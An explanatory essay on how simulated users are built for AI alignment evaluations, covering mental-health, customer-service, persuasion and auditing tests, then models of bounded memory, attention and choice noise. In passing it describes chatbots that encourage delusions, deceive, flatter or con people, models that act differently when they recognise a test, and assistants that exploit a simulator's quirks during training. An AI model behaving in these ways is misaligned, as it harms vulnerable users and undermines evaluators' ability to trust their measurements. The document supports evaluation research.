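# Can limits on memory, attention and precision make simulated users realistic enough for alignment evaluation?

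## What is a simulated user, and what is it used for in alignment evaluation?

A simulated user is a program that takes the human's part in a conversation or task with an AI system. It is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instructed to write what a person would write. Researchers and AI companies use simulated users in alignment evaluation, which tests whether an AI system acts as its developers and users intend, for example without deceiving, flattering or manipulating people. Language models remember more than people do and overlook less, so some researchers limit the simulated user to make it remember less, miss some information and choose less consistently, as people do. Some tests need a more realistic simulated user than others.

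One such test, VERA-MH, examines how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), practising clinicians wrote the characters for its simulated users. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, ran the test with ten characters. Each had an age, a background, symptoms, a level of suicide risk from none to immediate, and a tendency either to speak openly or to hint. A language model played one character in a conversation with a chatbot for up to 20 turns. Another language model then graded the chatbot on five criteria, including whether it noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user toward human help. Combining three chatbots, three user models and ten characters gave 90 conversations. In half of them, the chatbot got the worst grade for asking about risk directly, because it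 never established whether the person was suicidal or in danger.

Clinicians graded the same conversations, and their consensus agreed with the grading model at 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The clinicians agreed with each other about as well (0.77). They had more doubts about the simulated users, giving them a median realism rating of 4 out of 5 for how they came across as people with mental health concerns, but only 3 for how they communicated. Some clinicians remarked that the users repeated themselves.

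### The parts of a test

VERA-MH has four parts that most tests of this kind share. The system under test is the chatbot being evaluated, or the agent, if it also takes actions such as changing a booking. The simulated user talks to it. The scenario sets who the user is, what the user wants and what the surroundings contain, such as a company's refund policy or a faulty phone. The judge gives a verdict on what happened.

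In customer-service tests, a short program can replace the language model as judge by checking whether the right entry ended up in the database. In some persuasion tests, the simulated user supplies the score by reporting how much its opinion has changed, so an unrealistic user directly makes the measurement less accurate. When a judge looks only at what the system under test wrote, the user matters less, though its messages still influence the conversation.

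### The main uses

One everyday use of simulated users is testing customer service agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) simulates a customer whose mobile phone isn't working properly. The customer has a mock phone with 30 functions, such as switching airplane mode on or off, and the agent has to find the fault and talk the customer through the repair. A program then checks whether the phone works. Some customers are given an "easy" persona who knows phones, and others a "hard" one who has little technical knowledge. The AI agents did about 20 percentage points worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves.

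Tying the simulated customer to a mock phone also made it more reliable. Its error rate was 16 percent, compared with 40 percent for the simulated shopper in the retail part of the older τ-bench. A lower error rate does not necessarily make a simulated customer more like a real one. The newer *τ-Knowledge* (2026), set in a bank, scripts some of the customer's behaviour and leaves the rest to a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones on τ-bench.

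Automated auditing can test a wider range of behavior. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. Petri starts from a "seed", a plain-language description of something a researcher wants to probe, such as whether a model will encourage a user's delusion. An auditor model plans the test, writes the user's messages and simulates the environment, including the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy (putting agreement with the user above accuracy) and other faults. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seeds.

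Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models will sabotage AI research. The nonprofit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds.

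Much of the recent work on Petri aims to make conversations look like ordinary use to the model under test, because a model that recognises a test may not behave as it usually does. In January 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that checks the auditor at every turn for unrealistic behaviour. An auditor could convince the model under test and still imitate a person poorly, since the model is not a reliable judge of how people forget or lose patience.

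Tests that simulate vulnerable or distressed users often use the same tools. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used Petri to combine five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or permission for something risky. They had the 30 resulting characters talk to each of nine chatbots three times. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on and was worst with characters experiencing psychosis or mania.

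They also took the user message that came just before a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning, so the verdict on a chatbot can depend on the wording of a single simulated message. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated users against real patients. These users were also instructed to draw out a safety failure, unlike most patients. The newest test in this line, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), puts six characters at two stages of a crisis, from passive thoughts of suicide to an explicit plan, and has them speak the languages of Singapore.

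In tests of persuasion, the simulated user is the person the tested model tries to persuade. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published tests on the same fifteen models. In one, a model has five rounds to talk a simulated person into eating less meat, and the score is the change in that person's answers to a questionnaire. In another, the model plays a con artist, and the score is the money it extracts. The tests ranked the models very differently. Their average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and seven different models came first on at least one test. This is partly because a model that refuses to con anyone scores zero, the same as a model that tries and fails. Every test that needed a simulated user had the same model play it, so a change of simulator cannot explain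 the disagreement.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) avoids some of this by counting attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. A simulated person starts with little belief in a claim, and an evaluator model decides whether each message from the system under test tries to increase that belief.

Simulated users also provide feedback in training. In reinforcement learning, an assistant tries out replies, and training makes the replies that earn a high reward more likely. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, had assistants converse with simulated users while separate judge models set the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user, which rates each reply from the user's point of view during the conversation. Small assistants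 trained on these ratings satisfied more items on a quality checklist than assistants trained with an outside judge, and their training took far less computation. A simulated user that sets the reward grades the assistant throughout training, so any oddity in its preferences can end up in the assistant.

### Why not use real people?

Some harms take a whole conversation to appear. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, point out that emotional dependence or manipulation can build up from replies that each look harmless, so a test that grades one answer to one question will miss it. Somebody has to keep talking, and people are expensive. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, puts the price of a research participant at $18 to $61 an hour and that of a simulated one at about two cents. (Kang describes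 this as a saving of 90 to 300 times; the figures imply ten times that.)

It is also hard to repeat a conversation with a real person, because they remember the first one. With a simulated user, a tester can send the same character to nine chatbots, or return to the fourth turn and try a different message. Some tests would also be wrong to run on people, such as sending someone in a manic episode to a chatbot to find out whether it encourages their mania. Ibrahim and colleagues see simulation as promising for such cases, including tests that involve young people or people with mental health problems.

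### The worry, and some terms

A language model told to play a person still has its own memory and knowledge. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, call the result a "superuser": it knows more than the average person, answers too perfectly, and lacks the limits of human memory and attention. For example, the model playing the phone customer with little technical knowledge was trained on a lot of text about phones, and its input contains everything the agent has written so far, word for word. If the agent sends nine steps in one message, the simulated customer can carry out all nine. A real customer might do three and lose track, in which case the test would have passed an agent that fails its customers.

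The obvious remedy is to tell the model to act less capable. This kind of instruction is a persona prompt, which describes the sort of person to play but has no mechanism to enforce it. Suh and colleagues' basic version includes the line "You are role-playing as a human USER", and another version adds traits such as impatience. Models follow persona prompts loosely. In VERA-MH, clinicians who read the conversations judged that the user's openness about suicidal thoughts matched the level in the prompt only 36.5 percent of the time. This matters because a chatbot is most likely to miss users who only hint at such thoughts. Kang argues that the problem is the choice of model, because developers have trained chat models to be helpful assistants, which removed much of what makes users varied and difficult.

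A bounded-cognition parameter is a number that limits a modelled mind, such as how many items it holds, how fast it forgets or how noisy its choices are. For example, the parameter is five if a program deletes all but the last five notes before the model writes its next message. Unlike a persona prompt such as "You are forgetful", this deletion prevents the model from using the removed text, although the model keeps what it learned in training.

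*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) uses another mechanism. It gives a simulated target of persuasion explicit beliefs, which each message updates by the rules of probability. The simulated target scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary language models.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test or model captures what it is said to capture. Ibrahim and colleagues note that finding manipulative language in a chatbot's replies does not establish that the language changed anyone's decision. The question of validity also applies to simulated users. Deleting a program's notes makes it forget, but it remains to be shown that it forgets the way people do.

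A caricature is a simulated person with a few exaggerated traits and no ordinary variation, such as a depressed user who can talk only about despair. Limits on memory, attention and precision can produce caricatures as easily as persona prompts can, and a chatbot's performance with a caricature may be weak evidence of how it treats real people.

### Three claims about realism

Researchers who call a simulated user realistic may mean any of three things. Suppose real customers manage to carry out seven in ten of the instructions a phone-support agent gives them.

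A simulated customer that also succeeds seven times in ten gets a human-like score. On its own, this is weak evidence of realism, because adding random failures can lower a strong performer's score to the human average.

To make human-like mistakes, the simulated customer has to fail on the same instructions as people do. If people struggle with long messages but follow short ones easily, the simulator must do the same. This match is much harder to get by accident, and developers need it to learn which of the agent's habits cause trouble.

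The remaining claim is that the simulated user leads to the same verdict on the AI system as real people would, such as that an agent is safe to release or better than another. The verdicts can match even if the scores differ from those real people would produce. For example, a simulated customer with endless patience will make every agent look good. If it raises all their scores equally, their ranking stays the same, although a developer with a fixed pass mark would still let bad agents through. A simulated user that makes human-like mistakes in ordinary tasks can also lead to the wrong verdict, because an alignment evaluation may depend on whether the user notices the agent lying in a rare conversation.

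Suh and colleagues found a case where an assistant improved by a simulator's measure but not clearly in comparisons made by people. The assistant earned higher rewards after training with a role-playing language model. In a study with 283 people, however, it won only 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is statistically a tie. An assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58 percent. Training is a harder test of a simulator than a one-off evaluation because it rewards whatever works on the simulator, including behavior that exploits its quirks.

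## What is a bounded-cognition parameter, and how does it produce behaviour?

A program that keeps only a simulated user's last five notes determines what the user still knows, but not what the user does next. A customer who has forgotten the deadline for a refund might ask about it, guess, or carry on as if none existed. Predicting behaviour from a bounded-cognition parameter therefore also requires a rule for how people choose based on what they still know. The usual rule in this line of work is that people choose about as well as their limits allow.

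### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

Economists traditionally modelled people as if they knew the relevant facts about their options and could work out which was best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) proposed replacing this "economic man" with someone who chooses using only the information and computing power that people actually have. This idea became known as bounded rationality.

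Some limits on a person's choices come from the world, such as which shops are open. Simon pointed out that others come from the person, such as how fast they can run and how much they can compute.

He also described how a limited person might choose. Someone selling a house, for example, may have to answer each offer before seeing the next. The seller can set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer that reaches it, instead of working out the best possible price. Psychologists call this satisficing, and it can save a lot of thought. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can go about 10²⁴ ways. In two positions he tried, a player looking for clearly winning outcomes needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

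The term "bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality (*Bounded Rationality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, complain that psychologists often use it without stating which limit they mean or how it constrains people. A claim that vague is consistent with infinitely many models of the mind.

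A stricter definition came from artificial intelligence. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian developed the idea of a bounded-optimal program, which does at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run. Even a slow machine can have one, because the program is compared only with others that could run on that machine.

In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) applied this standard to people. A model in their framework specifies an environment, a limited machine and a measure of success, and predicts that people will behave as the best program for that machine would. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, writing in *Science* in 2015, also used the name "computational rationality" for an approach meant to cover brains, minds and machines. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) extended the idea from people's decisions to the mental steps behind them, which should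 also make good use of limited resources.

Lieder and Griffiths bring this work together as resource-rational analysis. In simplified form, the mental procedure h that a person should use is:

best h = the h that maximises E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used]

E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. The choice is limited to procedures that a human brain can carry out. The cost is an opportunity cost, since time and attention spent on one decision aren't available for the next.

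Suppose a user can respond to an AI system's answer in three ways. If they trust it, they spend no effort and are right 80 percent of the time. Skimming a source takes 3 points of effort and raises this to 90 percent, and careful reading takes 15 points and raises it to 98 percent. If being right is worth 10 points, the user should just trust the answer, which earns 8 points on average, against 6 for skimming after subtracting the effort. If being right is worth 50 points, skimming is best, and at 500 careful reading is best.

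*Pause before action* simulates the same trade-off for thinking time. The benefit of thinking longer levels off while the downside keeps growing, so the net benefit peaks and then falls.

Lieder and Griffiths think people approximate the solution to this equation with simple rules, which come mostly from evolution, childhood and experience. Solving it in their heads would often take more thought than the decision itself. There is some evidence for this view. According to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, players' thinking times reflect both how much a position rewards thought and the disadvantage of using up the clock. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to reading in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*. But people don't always get the balance right. Lieder and Griffiths cite research in which people gathered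 more information than was worthwhile for simple perceptual judgements, such as which way most dots on a screen are moving.

### Why not just add errors?

A much easier way to make a simulated user less capable is to have it make mistakes at a fixed rate, say 20 percent. This lowers its score, but the rate stays the same whatever is at stake. By contrast, the user who chooses between trusting, skimming and reading is wrong 20 percent of the time when little depends on the answer, 10 percent when more does, and 2 percent when a lot does, even though nothing about the user has changed.

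Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of or hears, seems to vary in this way. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which people start from that number and adjust it in steps, each of which takes time. The model predicts the most anchoring when the penalty for taking time is high and there is no penalty for mistakes. In an online experiment, people estimated when a bus would arrive under different penalties for time and error. The amount of anchoring changed with the penalties, and incentives could reduce it. A simulated user with a fixed error rate would not reproduce these changes, and would do equally well with an agent that hurries people and one that gives them time.

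A parameter can enter this kind of model as either a hard limit or a penalty. A hard limit might let a simulated user hold at most five notes, while a penalty per note would let the user hold more when there was a good reason to. Ma and Woodford, in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, point out that the two predict different reactions when circumstances change. Raising the stakes can make a user with the hard limit choose better notes, but not hold more than five.

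### Memory

Memory models mostly use capacity, decay or both. Capacity is the number of items a person can hold at once, for which four is a common estimate. When a new item arrives and the store is full, something has to go, typically the oldest item. Decay removes items as time passes. If r is the retention probability, the chance that an item survives one more step, then:

P(still remembered after n steps) = rⁿ

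With r = 0.8, an item has a 64 percent chance of lasting two steps, 51 percent of lasting three and 33 percent of lasting five.

Capacity and decay can produce nearly the same score through different mistakes. In the earlier example, the phone-support agent sends nine steps in one message. A customer who holds four items and drops the oldest first will remember only the last four steps, and so will start in the middle of the repair. Another customer takes in all nine steps but forgets with r = 0.8 while working through them, one per turn. This customer is certain to do the first step, but has an 80 percent chance of still knowing the second when its turn comes and only a 17 percent chance for the ninth. On average, this customer completes 4.3 steps, mostly early ones. The agent's developer would see nearly the same number of completed steps for both customers, even though the first forgets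 the early steps and the second mostly forgets the later ones.

A constant r is the simplest assumption, but a rather strong one. It implies that a memory that has lasted fifty turns is as likely to be forgotten on the next turn as one just formed, and that an urgent warning is as likely to be forgotten as a greeting. A modeller can let r depend on an item's age or importance, but must then justify more numbers.

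### Attention

Limits on attention determine what reaches memory. The simplest attention parameter is a miss rate m, the probability that the user overlooks a given piece of information. The user still remembers a warning n steps later with probability (1 − m) × rⁿ, where r is the probability of retaining it from one step to the next. If the user misses one item in ten and r is 0.8, the probability is 29 percent after five steps.

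A miss rate takes no account of whether looking harder would be worthwhile. Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims proposed in 2003, puts a price on attention instead. The person decides what to notice so as to maximise:

expected utility − c × (bits of information taken in)

The parameter c is the penalty for each bit of information a person takes in. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The amount of information is measured as mutual information, which is how much a person's perception reduces their uncertainty about the true situation. A penalty makes some biological sense. According to *Rational inattention in mice*, living things have limited energy for processing signals, so they have to base their choices on imprecise and biased perceptions.

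Suppose a user earns one point for each piece of advice they handle correctly, by accepting it if it's good or rejecting it if it's bad, and loses 0.35 points for each bit of information they take in while reading it. If half the advice is bad, the user should read with some care, and will handle 88 percent of it correctly. If only one piece in ten is bad, the best policy is to stop reading and accept everything, including all the bad advice. The user is then right 90 percent of the time without losing any points, and any reading would lose more points than it gained.

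With a fixed miss rate, the user would catch the same share of bad advice in both cases. The difference matters for alignment evaluation because a test may contain far more bad advice than ordinary use. People who react as the theory predicts would be more watchful in the test than in ordinary use.

Rational inattention assumes that every kind of information takes the same effort to process, but Lieder and Griffiths note that people tend to concentrate on a few things and ignore others completely. They describe an alternative by the economist Xavier Gabaix, in which a person works out which few variables deserve attention and uses default values for the rest. A simulated user of this kind who never reads the line about fees would act as if the fee were the usual one.

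### Noise

People who face the same choice twice don't always choose the same way. The standard formula, called softmax, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × value), where β is the inverse temperature. For two options this becomes:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

At β = 0, a person chooses between two options at random, with equal probability. If one option is worth 2 points more than the other, the person picks it 88 percent of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 5.

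A lapse rate ε covers choices made without regard to the information at hand, such as pressing a button absent-mindedly. If a lapsing person picks at random among N options, then:

P(choose A) = (1 − ε) × (softmax probability of A) + ε/N

Softmax errors become rare as the stakes rise, but the lapse rate stays the same. With β = 1 and no lapses, a user choosing between two options picks the one that is 10 points worse about once in 22,000 choices. With a lapse rate of 10 percent, the same user picks it about once in 20. If an evaluation measures rare, serious user mistakes, its result may depend almost entirely on the lapse rate, ε.

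A penalty on attention can also produce the noise formula. *Decision, Inference, and Information* explains that trading off expected utility against a penalty on information leads to partly random choices. In rational inattention, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value) times how often the person chooses that option overall, where β is about 0.69 divided by the penalty per bit. A large penalty therefore makes people's choices look noisy and also pulls them towards the options they usually choose.

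### A forgetful user who acts sensibly

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) combines a memory limit with softmax choice. Its example is someone looking for a misplaced phone, who checks several seemingly irrelevant places because they have forgotten where they last used it. The search looks irrational to anyone who knows where the phone is, but it makes sense given what the person remembers.

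Their model keeps two histories, the true record of what the user has seen and done and the user's memory of it, which can become inaccurate. At each step, the program adds the newest observation to the memory, and then a random process with a parameter θ may alter anything stored there, however old.

The user then forms a biased belief by applying Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence) to the remembered history as if it were accurate. With a perfect memory, the user could update the previous belief using only the newest observation. But old memories may have changed since the last update, so the program recalculates the belief from the whole remembered history every time.

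Finally, the user picks an action by applying a softmax to the value of each action under this belief. These values come from training on the task with the same level of forgetting, so the user's choices are adapted to a bad memory, even though it forms each belief as if that memory were accurate.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in a hallway and can see only the squares around it. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent has to go to the arm at the top that has the same object. Reaching the correct arm earns up to one point, with fewer points the longer the agent takes, and reaching the wrong arm earns nothing. At each step, the program deletes each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, so the agent retains each one with probability 1 − θ.

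With θ = 0, the agent steps down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, it stays near the object longer and collects more sightings. The extra sightings help because the agent forgets each one independently. One sighting has a 22 percent chance of lasting three steps, but with three sightings, the chance that at least one lasts that long is 52 percent. At 0.7, the agent often sets off, forgets, and goes back for another look. At 1, it has no memory, so it doesn't look and picks an arm at random.

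The agent learned to linger and recheck because it was trained to do well with a poor memory, not because anyone programmed it to. Deleting a simulated user's notes doesn't by itself produce similar behaviour. A person who knows they forget may write down the steps or ask an agent to repeat them, but a simulated user has no reason to do either unless it expects to lose its notes.

Zhu and colleagues also trained an AI assistant to help these agents. The assistant could give a reminder for a small penalty or recommend a move for a larger one. It mostly left agents with θ up to 0.3 alone and gave moderately forgetful ones many more reminders. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on recommending moves, because the agent would probably forget a reminder straight away. If a developer tested assistants on simulated users with the wrong θ, the test could favour the wrong kind of help.

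All of this was in simulation, including a demonstration that the assistant could estimate θ from an agent's moves. Zhu and colleagues call the behaviour intuitively plausible but didn't compare it with human behaviour. They acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents, and that they assumed the user knows how the environment works.

The paper's settings are also easy to misapply, because its main text and appendix describe the noise parameter in opposite ways. The main text calls it an inverse temperature, which would make choices more reliable at higher values, while the appendix says higher values make choices more random. When two options differ by one point, the main experiments' setting of 3 means choosing the better one 95 percent of the time under the main text's description and 58 percent under the appendix's.

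The agent in the maze can't choose how well it remembers, but the framework in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) can include this choice. The usual mathematics of decisions under uncertainty assumes that an agent forms rational beliefs from what it observes. The framework drops this assumption and can treat forming memories as part of the decision problem, including the resources it uses. A user in such a model might decide that a warning is worth the effort of remembering but small talk is not.

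### The forgotten warning

A single decision can illustrate the difference between forgetting and noise. Early in a conversation, a user hears that real support staff never ask for a login code. Five turns later, an agent advises the user to send it a login code. With a retention probability of 0.8 per turn, the user still remembers the warning with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

If the user remembers the warning, rejecting the advice seems worth 2 points more than following it. If not, the advice looks helpful and rejecting it seems worth 1 point less. With an inverse temperature of 1, the user rejects the advice 88 percent of the time in the first case and 27 percent in the second. Overall:

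P(reject) = 0.33 × 0.88 + 0.67 × 0.27 = 0.47

A user with a perfect memory and the same amount of noise would reject the advice 88 percent of the time. More noise lowers this figure, but never below 50 percent, because even a user who chooses at random rejects half of all bad advice.

| Inverse temperature | Rejects with perfect memory | Rejects with retention 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
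| 1 | 88% | 47% |
| 2 | 98% | 40% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 33% |

Higher precision has opposite effects in the two columns. It helps a user who remembers the warning but harms a forgetful one, who acts more consistently on a mistaken belief. Forgetting biases the decision here, while noise only moves the rejection rate toward 50 percent. Lapses have the same effect as noise if lapsing users pick at random. If they always press "accept", the rejection rate can fall below 50 percent, but in that case the modeller has specified the bias directly.

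The bias depends on what the user believes after forgetting the warning. If the advice then looked neutral instead of helpful, the user would reject it 62 percent of the time, and more forgetting could not lower that rate below half. The value of minus 1 matters as much as the retention probability, and evidence for it may be harder to find.

Matching a person's overall score doesn't reveal which kind of limit they have. A noisy user with perfect memory and an inverse temperature of 0.2 rejects the bad advice 60 percent of the time. So does a forgetful user with an inverse temperature of 1 and a retention probability of 0.88. Suppose a developer changes the system to repeat the warning just before the decision. The forgetful user's rejection rate rises to 88 percent, while the noisy user's stays at 60 percent. A developer who tests with the noisy user would conclude that the reminder is useless,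 although it might protect many real people.

### Can the theory explain anything at all?

If researchers assume that people always do their best within their limits, they can easily explain away foolish behaviour by adding a limit, or assuming that thinking takes more effort, until the foolish choice comes out as the best one available. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014), who support the approach, describe a method close to this. When a prediction fails, the researcher has an opportunity to revise the theory of the limits, while the assumption that people choose optimally is "maintained (but not tested)".

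Several of the commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths' article discuss this problem. Bates, Sims and Jacobs observe that the supposed limit changes with the subject: time in decision-making, storage in memory, effort in communication. They warn that without rules about what counts as a limit, the approach may lead to overfitting and "just-so" theorizing. They would always use a limit on how much information a person can process. Lewis and Howes, who had proposed a very similar method, worry about the extra freedom that comes with choosing costs.

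Davis and Marcus are more hostile. They consider the claim meaningless in its most general form, because the way a brain is built limits everything it does. They also doubt that people balance effort against results very well, and mention drunk drivers and parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord.

The example of the forgotten warning shows how easily this freedom arises. Suppose a researcher observes real users rejecting the bad advice 47 percent of the time. A retention probability of 0.8 fits if users who have forgotten the warning value rejecting the advice 1 point less than accepting it. A retention probability of 0.7 fits equally well if that difference is 0.46 points. The researcher could report either probability as the users' memory limit.

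Lieder and Griffiths reply that they use optimality to generate hypotheses about how the mind works, which experiments must then test, and not to prove that people are rational. They reject the charge of just-so stories, saying their method already requires limits to be "empirically grounded or empirically tested". They also defend using several kinds of limit, arguing that running out of time is different from running out of memory. But they agree that identifying people's limits is a critical bottleneck and that the field needs a more principled way to do it.

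I think this is a good defence of the method, but it gives no protection to a particular model whose builder skips the testing.

 

In the example, a longer delay would distinguish the two explanations. They predict the same rejection rate after five turns, but after twenty the first predicts that users reject the advice 28 percent of the time and the second predicts 39 percent.

Some of Lieder and Griffiths' other answers are less reassuring. Mandelbaum, Won, Gross and Firestone describe an illusion in which people lift one heavy box, then lift it together with two light ones, and report that the single box felt heavier than all three together. Lieder and Griffiths respond with a model that reproduces the illusion by assuming people have certain prior expectations about volume and density. The assumption may be correct, but they added it to explain a result they already knew. Likewise, Davis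 and Marcus ask why people recognise hundreds of old schoolmates but can't remember a ten-digit number, and Lieder and Griffiths suggest that memory may suit the problems our ancestors faced. That is plausible but hard to turn into a number for a simulated user.

Another objection is that it is unclear how people could have found the best procedures. Lieder and Griffiths leave much of this work to evolution, but *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the resulting problem is itself intractable, meaning that no realistic amount of computation can solve it in general. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people are only roughly resource-rational. Training may teach simulated users ways around a limit that real people never discover. For example, the agent in the maze learns to go back and check when its memory fails. In another of Davis and Marcus's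 examples, people forget where they parked at the shopping mall, although noting the spot would have taken a few seconds.

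## Do models built from limits predict people better than models learned from human data?

In the direct comparisons so far, mostly from board games, neural networks trained on records of human behaviour usually predict people better than models built from limits. The networks are trained without any theory of memory or attention. Models built from limits need far less data and are better at showing why people go wrong. Both kinds of model can be tested on choices that played no part in building them. This is harder than explaining known choices, because a researcher who chooses a limit after seeing what people did can explain almost any behaviour.

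Board games suit this comparison because websites record every position, every move and every player's rating. Predicting the exact move is also a demanding test, since the model has to make the same mistakes as people in the same positions.

### Weakened chess engines

Chess programs beat every human player, so websites weaken them to give people a chance, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they look. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) tested whether this makes a program play like a weaker person. They limited Stockfish, then the computer world champion, to search depths from 1 to 15 and compared its choices with the moves people made in online games. They used about 500,000 positions for each of nine groups of players, rated from 1100 to 1900 on a website where the average rating was 1525.

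Depth-limited versions of Stockfish chose the same move as the person between 33 and 41 percent of the time. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor even for a fairly weak player, although it plays far better than that player. Limiting depth lowered Stockfish's results to a human level but didn't make its moves more human.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then took the design of Leela, a chess engine that learns by playing against itself, and trained it on human games instead. The resulting model, Maia, predicts a person's next move without looking ahead. Its nine versions were each trained on 12 million games from one rating group. At their best, they predicted 51 to 53 percent of moves, compared with 46 percent for the best version of Leela. Each version was most accurate for players rated close to the group it was trained on.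 Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did.

The comparison favored Maia, though, because it learned from over 100 million human games, while nobody had adjusted Stockfish to resemble people. The result is evidence against using a depth-limited superhuman engine to predict people, but not against limits in general.

### Adding search to a model of human play

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, started from human play and put the limit on top. They trained a network on about 6 million human moves. A search program then begins with the network's guesses and explores what might follow. The limit, which they call the inference budget, is the number of positions the program explores before it has to choose. They estimate it from the moves of each group of players, and average over the possible budgets:

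P(move) = Σ P(budget b) × P(move after exploring b positions)

Suppose a strong move looks bad at first. After exploring 10 positions, the program picks it 20 percent of the time, and after 100 positions, 90 percent of the time. If a group of players uses the small budget for 70 percent of their moves and the large one for the rest, the model predicts they will find the move 41 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9). A model based on softmax noise can't make this kind of prediction, because its error rate depends on how good a move is, not how hard it is to find. The calculation also takes little compute, since one long search passes through every shorter budget.

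In chess, the human-trained network alone predicted 42.1 percent of moves. Adding a search with the same budget for every player raised this to 43.6 percent, and estimating separate budgets for players of different ratings raised it to 44.2 percent. The gain was small, but the estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as one would expect. These accuracy figures aren't comparable with Maia's because Jacob and colleagues used different data from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg.

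Jacob and colleagues' method beat a noise model by 44 percent to 20 in a maze, but the maze walkers were programs they had built to search to a fixed depth, so their model already contained the right explanation. They also tested both models on records of real people describing a colour so that a partner could pick it out of three. The two models were almost level, at 84.0 and 83.9 percent, when budgets depended on the players' skill. When budgets depended on the difficulty of the colours, the noise model was slightly ahead, by 83.5 percent to 82.7.

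Search helped here even though it had lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. A likely reason is that Jacob and colleagues' formula keeps the final choice close to the network's initial prediction of what a person would play.

Allie, the subject of *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also combines human data with search. It learns from human games how long people think about a position, and searches for longer where people would. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, the average gap in skill was only 49 rating points, much smaller than without search. But search hardly improved Allie's predictions of human moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare several models on the same 884,049 positions:

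| Model | Looks ahead? | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

Maia-3 is Monroe and colleagues' own model. It has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters, and much of its accuracy comes from a network design that fits the geometry of a chessboard. The table's comparison slightly favors the newer models, because Maia and Maia-2 use only the current position as input, while the others also use earlier moves.

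Both this test and the original Maia test left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which are especially hard to predict. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people act in a hurry, when limits on attention may matter most.

### A planner that overlooks things

The most detailed model built from limits plays four-in-a-row, a simpler game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a line wins. The model, built by van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, plans ahead but has several human weaknesses.

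On each move, the model has a small chance of playing at random. Otherwise, it ignores a random selection of board features, such as three pieces in a row, for that move. It scores a position by counting the remaining features, with a weight for each type, and adding noise. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line that looks best so far and discarding moves that look much worse. After each extension, it has a fixed chance of stopping and playing the best move it has found.

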